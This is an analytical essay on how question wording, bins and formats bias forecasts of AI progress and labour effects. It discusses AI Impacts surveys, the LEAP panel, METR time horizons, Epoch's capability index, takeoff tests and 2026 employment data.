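Suppose w is 0.3 and she believes that an AI milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 20% chance from 2031 to 2040, a 20% chance from 2041 to 2060, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. If those are the four bins, she will answer 14.5%, 21.5%, 21.5% and 42.5%, which implies a 57.5% chance by 2060. If the four bins are instead "by 2060", "2061 to 2080", "2081 to 2100" and "later or never", her answer for 2060 will be 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 50%, or 42.5%, even though she still believes the chance is 50%.

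A yes-or-no hypothesis has two bins, so the pull is towards 50%. With the same 30% weight on an even split, a forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance would answer 18.5%. If the event were one of four bins, she would answer 11%. Splitting a broad question into many yes-or-no hypotheses therefore distorts the answers for unlikely events most.

Letting the bins influence an answer is sometimes reasonable. A respondent who knows little about a subject may assume that the researchers chose each bin because it was a serious possibility. That assumption is sensible if the researchers did choose the bins that way, but it misleads the respondent if they only wanted round numbers.

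Trading for money doesn't reliably remove the effect either. In 2013 Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Fox and Thomas Langer reported that prices were biased towards an equal share for each bin, both in a laboratory market and in a several-week experiment where people traded on basketball and World Cup football. Prices from horse races and markets in economic statistics fitted the same pattern, though there are other possible explanations for those data.

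Trading may not remove the error, because the prices in each market can add up to 100% and still be wrong, so a trader needs a better forecast to make money. She has a sure profit only if two markets divide the same question differently. Suppose the three bins up to 2060 trade at a total of 57.5 cents in one market, and "by 2060" trades at 42.5 cents in another. She can sell the three, buy the one and keep 15 cents whatever happens. Long-range questions about AI seldom have two such markets with enough money in them.

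### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The best-known example from AI forecasting is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked random subsets of them about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do each job better and more cheaply than people.

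Machines that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation, so the milestone for occupations should not come later than the one for tasks. But when Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves, the average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Two earlier surveys also found a gap. In one of them, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away.

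| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The survey's definitions of both milestones include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither milestone requires AI to be in use. Some accounts nevertheless explain the gap by saying that the second one does. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, says that the second milestone "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents may have made the same mistake, and Grace and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the gap.

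They also point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This could explain part of the gap, but the risk of disruption would have to be large. Suppose the curve for tasks reached 80% (an invented figure) by 2116. To bring that down to 50%, respondents would need to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevented the milestone from being reached by then.

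The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. A single occupation that can't yet be automated is enough to delay full automation, so these questions spelled out ways the answer could still be "not yet", much as Tversky and Koehler's question spelled out the natural causes of death. The largest group of answers (91) named computer and mathematical jobs, which are close to the respondents' own work.

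Nobody knows how much each of these differences contributed, because the two questions differed in all these ways at once. A later survey could test the differences separately by showing some respondents the four occupations before the question about tasks, and giving others the assumption about disruption before the question about occupations. Until then, anyone who quotes 2047 as the date AI researchers expect should also quote 2116.

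### A date for each probability, or a probability for each date

The AI Impacts surveys also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers describe points on a cumulative distribution, so the form should make no difference.

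In the 2023 survey, the forecast reached a 50% chance of machines that could do every task in 34 years when respondents gave probabilities and in 17 years when they gave dates. In a separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), asking for dates made the expected wait 57% shorter than asking for probabilities.

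One possible cause is that asking for dates makes it hard to answer "never". A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone will never arrive can't truthfully give a date by which it is 90% likely to have arrived, but she has to enter one. If she writes "100 years", the survey's analysts will fit a curve that rises to 100%. If they had asked for probabilities instead, she could have written 60% for 50 years and shown more of her doubt.

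Fixed periods can mislead too. Respondents may infer from a form that ends at 50 years that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait, and those with no strong view may spread their answers evenly across the scale. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate, and give the two equal weight. Equal weighting reduces the influence of either form, but it doesn't show that the midpoint is right.

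The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement is still informative, because both surveys used both forms. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates, at 34 years, was sooner than the 2022 combined estimate of 37 years. Biases that stay roughly constant largely cancel out when researchers compare answers from different years, but they still affect any single date reported in a headline.

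### The share of a panel and the chance of an event

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had a different problem in 2025. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at that point as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported these predicted shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

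In November that year, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the national vote doesn't mean he had a 55% chance of becoming president. Similarly, a respondent who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" could be 51% or 99% sure of that figure, and the survey would record 30% either way.

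titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the institute had mixed up. The simplest asks for the chance that progress will be rapid. Another asks for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The survey asked for the share of the panel that will choose "rapid".

Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if rapid progress happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

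To predict what share of the panel will choose "rapid", a forecaster also needs to estimate how many members will choose it in each outcome. In titotal's example, she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 of the 57 members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it does not. The expected number is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members, which is 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20 members and 35%, slightly less than these inputs produce.) The panel's scoring rule penalises squared error, so her best answer is the average, 37%. If the rule penalised absolute error, her best answer would be the median, which is 13 members, or 23%.

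The same arithmetic works in reverse. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share who will choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share who will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is v = pa + (1 − p)b, so p = (v − b)/(a − b). An answer of 23% is consistent with very different beliefs about AI:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
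|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The share equals the probability only in the first row, which requires a panel that is unanimous and always right. Bouchard bases a further objection on such a panel. If volcanologists in 2050 will all agree on whether a volcano has erupted, someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should apparently say that 100% of them will report one. But under squared error she should say 51%, the probability-weighted average of the two possible results. In the real question, however, AI progress is harder to recognise than an eruption, and respondents had to work out the scoring for themselves.

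Many respondents probably didn't read the question as intended. The scenarios and instructions took up three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question. Some respondents may have answered with a probability and others with a share, so the 23% could be an average of answers to different questions.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed under Bouchard's post that it should have said "best matching", but defended presenting the results as probabilities. He argued that predictions about a panel's future verdict can be scored, which lets researchers reward accuracy. His colleague Ezra Karger told titotal that even a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can make a useful prediction about what the others will say. Karger also said that this question had no large effect on the report's five main findings,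 because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

Those are good reasons to ask about the panel, but they don't justify reading the answers as beliefs about AI. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The new description is accurate, but it doesn't show which question each respondent had in mind.

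In a later survey by Karger and colleagues, which asked for probabilities, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. We would expect a lower figure if vote shares had inflated the 23%, but the respondents were different people answering at a different time. In its spring 2026 AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists directly for the probability of a majority verdict, though they still had to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology.

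### Where the slowest bin starts

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of day-long freelance software jobs, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. None of the three scenarios describes a world in which AI stops improving. Bouchard worried that the label "slow" would make this much progress sound like the least that could happen.

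Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that a world with less progress would still match the slow scenario best. The three bins therefore cover every outcome, but that doesn't prevent respondents from being pulled towards equal shares. If a respondent believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance and gives equal shares a weight of 0.3, she will answer 17% with three bins. Adding a fourth bin for "little or no progress" would lower her answer to 14.5%.

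People also disagreed about how demanding the slow scenario was. In a comment under titotal's article, Bouchard put its chance of coming true by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%, while Murphy reported that some panellists thought it already had. The software part looks much less demanding now that Claude Opus 4.6 has reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, although those are not freelance jobs. The scenario also includes robots, and Bouchard notes that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

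A respondent who thinks the software will arrive on time and the robots will be late has to decide which matters more when choosing a scenario. Two people with the same expectations could choose different ones, and readers could not tell why from the percentages. Murphy argues that describing every combination would take many more scenarios, and that tired respondents give worse answers. That is a real problem, but adding a single bin for stagnation would have made little extra work for respondents.

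### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

A question's format can greatly change people's answers when probabilities are small. Bouchard cites a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents gave a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they completed the phrase "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

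A few careless respondents can't explain a gap between medians, since at least half of the first group answered 5% or more. A percentage scale may lead people to choose a small whole number when they mean "very unlikely". Writing 0.00001% takes some confidence with decimals, while "1 in 10 million" is as easy to write as "1 in 10".

The second format may also bias answers, because mentioning something as rare as a lightning strike could suggest that the right answer is rare too. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Murphy considers the result a problem of measuring low probabilities rather than evidence about question wording in general, which is a fair reason not to expect errors of this size in answers near 50%.

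Averaging the two formats, as AI Impacts does with dates, would not help much here because the result depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean of the two medians is about 2.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1 in 17,000. A government would treat extinction as one of its most pressing risks if it used the first figure, but might rank it below many others if it used the second.

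Trained forecasters may be less sensitive to the answer format than the public, but that needs testing. This matters for studies such as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic and existential risks (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Researchers could randomly assign such forecasters to give percentages without examples, odds without examples, or odds with examples ranging from common to extremely rare events. Comparing the groups would show how much the format affects their forecasts.

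### Tests that reveal the effect

The simplest test is to ask about the complement. One random group gives the chance that a milestone will arrive by 2040, and another gives the chance that it won't. If the averages are 45% and 70%, they add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong. A total of 100% doesn't show that wording has no effect, because Tversky and Koehler assume that people's answers for an event and its plain negation add up to 100% even when both would change if the question spelled out their parts. A better test therefore also gives some respondents a list of ways the milestone could fail to arrive by 2040.

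Reversing the order of scenarios or questions can also show whether the order affects people's answers. The LEAP survey could have shown half its respondents the rapid scenario first, and AI Impacts could have asked some researchers about all occupations before mentioning surgeons and truck drivers. If the answers differ, the survey teams should publish the results from both orders, because neither order is naturally the correct one.

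Varying the number of bins can help to estimate the underlying belief. Suppose respondents give an event 18.5% on average as a yes-or-no question and 11% when it is one of four outcomes. Under the formula above, the difference of 7.5 percentage points equals w/4, so w is 0.3. The belief is then (18.5% − 15%)/0.7, or 5%. This is a rough correction at best, because it works only if the pull is equally strong in both versions and the extra bins don't remind people of anything new.

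The panel's forecasts of AI's impact would suit such a test. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to divide their probability among levels of a scale on which credit cards are a technology of the decade and electricity is a technology of the century. Experts gave 35% to "technology of the century" by 2040 and 24% and 11% to the two levels above it, a total of 70%. If the pull towards equal shares affects the panel, the experts should give less than 70% to a single bin covering all three levels. The bins can't easily explain the 0.2-level rise in the experts' average over the previous nine months, because the panel answered the same question both times.

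For questions about a future panel, titotal recommends first asking respondents directly how likely each kind of progress is, then what they expect the panel to say. Only the second answer can be scored, but the first shows what the respondent thinks about AI. Asking what share of the panel will recognise rapid progress if it happens would provide one of the numbers that the vote share leaves out.

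These tests need more people to detect smaller differences. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions requires about 390 respondents per version, at the usual 5% significance level. A 15-point difference requires about 44. A survey the size of AI Impacts' can detect the smaller difference, but a panel of a few dozen specialists will usually miss it. Such a panel could answer both versions a few months apart, which removes differences between people from the comparison, although some panelists will remember and repeat their first answer.

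## How well do two bins fit questions about capability and labour?

Better survey design can reduce the influence of wording, but it can't help respondents who expect something that neither answer describes. Forecasters often ask whether AI progress will accelerate or hit barriers, and whether AI will complement workers or displace them. Researchers have measured AI progress and its effects on workers for several years, so we can compare each pair of answers with what happened.

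### Accelerating, steady or slowing?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, to track progress for longer than a single benchmark allows. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The pace has been roughly steady since then. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025) gave 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18, and Epoch AI's reading for September 2026 was about 14.

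Neither "accelerates" nor "hits barriers" describes steady progress. A forecaster who chose "accelerates" at the start of 2024 was right, but one who chose it a year later, expecting the pace to increase again, was wrong. "Hits barriers" would also have been wrong then, because the index kept rising almost twice as fast as it had in 2023.

Even people who agree on the data can disagree about whether progress is accelerating, because the answer depends on which periods they compare. The table treats the pace as exactly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after it.

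| Comparison made in April of | Last year against the year before | Last two years against the two before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 88% faster | 44% faster |
| 2026 | no change | 88% faster |
| 2027, if the pace holds | no change | 30% faster |
| 2028, if the pace holds | no change | no change |

The pace changes only once in this example, but anyone comparing two-year periods will keep finding an acceleration until 2028. A yes-or-no hypothesis about acceleration therefore has to state which two periods it compares.

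The reason the pace changed also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't seen. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This looks more like a switch to a kind of model that improves faster than like progress that keeps speeding up, and the two have very different implications for 2030.

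Some people expect both acceleration and barriers. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress sped up partly because companies began using more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing power, and a harder limit after 2030, when further growth would cost trillions of dollars. Epoch's index showed no clear slowdown by September 2026, but someone who holds this view could still choose either answer, depending on the date she has in mind.

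The answer may also depend on whether unreleased models count. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated that progress at the company had about doubled, and its benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. If the estimate is right, progress could be accelerating inside a company while the public record still looks steady.

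A better question would ask for the average pace between fixed dates and offer three answers: fewer than 10 points a year, 10 to 20, and more than 20. The middle answer covers all of Epoch's interval of 13 to 18, so ordinary measurement error would be unlikely to decide the result. With a single threshold at 15, the result would depend largely on chance if the present pace continued.

### How METR turns passes and failures into a time horizon

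METR's time horizons, another measure of progress, start from yes-or-no results. Researchers at METR, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, including 66 new short ones. They then had AI systems attempt the same tasks and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which gives the chance of success for tasks of each length. One way to write it is:

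P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR finds the horizon for another success rate by reading off the task length at which the curve reaches that rate.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, on the same tasks. These two points imply that b is about 0.585, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third. The other two rows in the table extend the same curve.

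| Success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The hypothesis that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle one-hour tasks was true at a 50% success rate and false at 80%. An employer who can't check the AI's work should care more about the 80% horizon. But a few careless errors on easy tasks could account for most of the result in the last row, so nobody should extend the curve too far.

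The gap between the two horizons also varies from model to model. Ziegler and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier systems were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Claude Opus 4.5's was almost eleven times shorter. The two horizons can therefore follow different trends. The tasks are mostly software work with clear goals, and AI systems did worse on messier tasks, so a horizon of five hours doesn't mean that AI can replace five hours of an ordinary employee's day.

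The estimated rate of progress depends on where the trend begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks in January and gave these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | When a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
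| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

In the last column, a month of full-time work is 167 hours, and the starting point is METR's figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The hypothesis that some system will reach a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 would be true on two of the trends and false on the other. The longest trend includes a period before the pace changed, while the shortest is based on fewer models. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had raised its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

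METR's tasks can no longer show clearly whether progress is speeding up. In spring 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks. Later results haven't resolved this. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied greatly depending on how cheating was treated. If future measurements stop rising, a forecaster who bet that progress would hit barriers shouldn't win until METR has tried harder tasks.

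"Accelerates" is ambiguous even with perfect measurements. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for a year, rising from 1.5 hours to 12, and then doubles every seven months, reaching about 39 hours by the end of the second year. Progress has slowed if we count doublings but accelerated if we count hours, since the horizon grew by 10.5 hours in the first year and about 27 in the second. A company deciding which projects to give to AI may care about the hours, while a researcher studying the causes of progress will probably prefer the doublings.

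### Asking which stage comes first

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking about the order of events or the time between them. This helps in arguments about an AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes to days. However, AI Impacts points out that people rarely specify what would show that a takeoff had happened.

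In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff counts as slow, or gradual, if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test doesn't depend on a date, so people who disagree about when takeoff will begin can still agree on what would count as gradual.

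Even the four-year doubling would be much faster than any on record. In an earlier post, *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but later doublings took 20 years or more. The largest proportional drop in the list is threefold, from 600 years to 200, while a drop from 20 years to four would be fivefold.

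A takeoff can count as gradual under the test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much. If human output grows by 3% a year, the economy will have grown by a factor of about 2.2 over the previous four years, so the takeoff passes the test. But annual growth in those four years would be about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53%, then more than 100% in the next. A government that waited for 11% growth before preparing would have about two years until the economy began doubling annually.

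A small change in the rate of AI growth can also change the result. In the same model, the takeoff counts as gradual if AI output grows by a factor of 3.1 each year and sudden if it grows by a factor of 3.4, although the two economies would look much alike to the people living in them. At a factor of ten, the economy would grow by only about 27% in the four years before it began to double in a single year, so the test separates very different worlds well.

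World output may also not reflect the change that matters most. AI could become dangerous, or a company could gain enormous power from it, before the economy grows much faster. Output statistics also measure progress poorly when some prices collapse. Suppose people divide their spending equally between two groups of goods, and AI makes one group cheaper. The cost of the original basket falls by 45% if those goods become ten times cheaper, and by only slightly more, almost exactly 50%, if they become 10,000 times cheaper.

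The test has two named outcomes, but others are possible. If AI raises world growth to 10% a year and keeps it there, output will double about every seven years and neither condition will ever be met. A catastrophe could also happen before either condition is met. Forecasters should therefore give separate probabilities to a gradual takeoff, a sudden one and neither.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks AI's abilities instead of the economy. Its successive milestones include an AI that can do the work of the best programmers at an AI company, one that can do the work of its best researchers, and eventually superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the group estimates how long human researchers would need to reach the next one, then shortens that time to account for help from AI systems.

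If people alone would need four years for a research step and AI makes research five times faster, the step will take about ten months. If AI only doubles the speed, it will take two years. Writing down both the time people would need alone and the speedup from AI shows whether two forecasters disagree about the difficulty of the remaining work or about how much AI will help.

Estimating the gaps between milestones separately also shows differences that a single date hides. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2035, but one expects the superhuman programmer in 2028 and the other in 2034. The first expects seven years to study powerful systems and pass laws, while the second expects one.

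Milestones still divide gradual change into steps. An AI may write excellent code long before it can decide which experiments are worth running, and it may be better than every human researcher at mathematics while failing at ordinary laboratory work. People who see milestones in a sequence are also more likely to assume that each will lead to the next, so forecasters need to assign some probability to progress stopping after the first.

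Adding up median gaps can also produce a badly misleading date. Suppose each of two independent gaps has a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten. The two medians add up to two years, but the chance that both gaps last one year is only 36%, so the median total is 11 years.

### Whole occupations or separate tasks

Questions about labour also need stages, because AI may be able to do a task without eliminating the job. Two influential studies of automation reached very different conclusions partly because they applied a yes-or-no threshold to different things.

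In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked which occupations computers could take over. With help from machine-learning experts, they labelled a sample of occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict those labels from official descriptions of each occupation, including how much dexterity, creativity and social skill it required. The model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above a chosen threshold as high risk, and these occupations employed a large share of US workers.

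Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title often do different work. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities with a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, then estimated a probability for each worker. Far fewer workers were above the threshold.

In an invented example, an economist studies 1,000 bookkeepers and 1,000 shop managers, and considers a job at high risk if AI can do at least 70% of its tasks.

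| Workers | Share of tasks AI can do | At high risk by occupation | At high risk by worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 bookkeepers | 90% | 400 | 400 |
| 600 bookkeepers | 60% | 600 | 0 |
| 100 shop managers | 80% | 0 | 100 |
| 900 shop managers | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | about 60% | 1,000 (50%) | 500 (25%) |

On average, 72% of a bookkeeper's tasks are automatable, so counting by occupation classes all bookkeepers as high risk, including 600 whose own work is below the threshold. The average for managers is 48.5%, so the same method misses 100 managers whose work is mostly automatable. Counting by worker halves the headline figure even though AI's abilities are the same. Reporting the automatable share of all tasks, without a threshold, would give a higher figure than either method, about 60%.

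Counting individual workers isn't necessarily more accurate. When a statistical model explains only part of the difference between jobs, its predictions tend to cluster around the average, so fewer of them exceed a high threshold. Some of the drop in Arntz and colleagues' estimate may have come from this clustering rather than from real differences between workers. Reporting the whole distribution of risk would show how much the estimate depended on the threshold.

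Neither study predicted that people at high risk would lose their jobs. If AI does 60% of a bookkeeper's tasks, her employer might dismiss more than half of its bookkeepers, or it might keep them all, lower its prices and take on more clients. Forecasters can't work out which will happen from the share of tasks AI can do, so they have to look at what employers do.

### What happened to jobs by 2026

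Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the 19% gap for young workers in payroll records from the company ADP. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4%. This is why they see no widespread displacement.

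Among 22- to 25-year-olds, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The 19% gap comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81. It combines losses in one group with growth in the other, and doesn't mean 19% of young workers in exposed jobs were dismissed.

The kind of AI use seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly work with it. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. More complementary use was associated with slightly higher growth among workers over 40 and had no clear association with growth among the youngest. AI may therefore displace a junior customer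 service worker while complementing an experienced manager.

#### Lost jobs, missing jobs and new jobs

A question about displacement has to distinguish between dismissing workers and not hiring them. ADP's records show that young people have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed fifth. The employment gap comes mainly from lower hiring. A hypothesis about AI layoffs could therefore resolve no even if AI was making it much harder for graduates to start a career.

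Surveys of workers also miss jobs that companies never advertised, because people can't report losing them. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and workers may not know why their employer dismissed or promoted them.

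European vacancy data suggest that fewer such advertisements are appearing. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports an analysis by the credit insurer Coface and a French employment observatory. In France, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI went with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release, compared with less exposed jobs in the same sector. The gaps were similar in Germany and Sweden. Unlike the American payroll data, the French figures also show a shortfall for experienced workers. Companies may be advertising fewer senior posts while keeping their senior staff, which would reduce vacancies before it reduced employment.

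AI investment is also creating jobs, often for different people. Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026) quotes Goldman Sachs economists who found weaker employment in fields such as marketing, graphic design and customer service. They also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. An out-of-work graphic designer gains little from a shortage of electricians, although weaker employment in some fields and growth in others may cancel out in the national total.

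New jobs may also arrive later than the job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) studies this delay by comparing employment at existing firms with employment at new ones in the United States since 1978. If new firms provide most of the new work, an early cut-off date will favour "displaces" and a later one may favour "complements", even if neither forecaster has misunderstood the technology.

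#### Wages and hours

Employers can also respond to AI by changing pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in the growth of base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Their figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations. Wages may also be slow to adjust, so the result so far shows that employers have changed hiring more than base pay, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI on earnings.

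None of these figures measures hours well. If a company cuts every full-time employee's week from 40 hours to 36, it uses 10% less labour but employs the same number of people, so a hypothesis about employment would not capture the change. The workers might see the shorter week as a partial loss of their jobs or as a benefit of the technology, depending on what happened to their pay.

### Did AI cause the gap?

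Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures don't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The spread of remote work and the disruption of schooling during the pandemic also affected young people over the same period. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) lists both as explanations alongside AI and notes that all three could be partly true.

Remote work might make employers less willing to hire inexperienced people they can't easily supervise. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who thinks remote work is the more likely cause because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also favoured remote work over AI as the explanation. But in the payroll data, accounting for remote work only reduces the gap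 between the most and least exposed occupations from about 18 percentage points to 15.

Adjusting for education changes the result more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap falls to about 9. If the pandemic's effect on students explains the difference, the smaller number is the better estimate. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

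Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation for the earlier version of the Stanford results, and several researchers have suggested that rising interest rates in 2022 caused them. The interest-rate explanation has weakened because the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also leaves the estimate almost unchanged, though the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may fit office jobs poorly.

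The starting date matters here as much as it does for AI progress. Among young workers, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of the points lost to the end of the pandemic boom. The other 17 took exposed occupations below where they were before the boom. A return to normal can explain much of the fall since 2020, but not why it continued after 2022.

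Other data show smaller effects or none. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Some young people may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the ADP figures would exaggerate the national loss.

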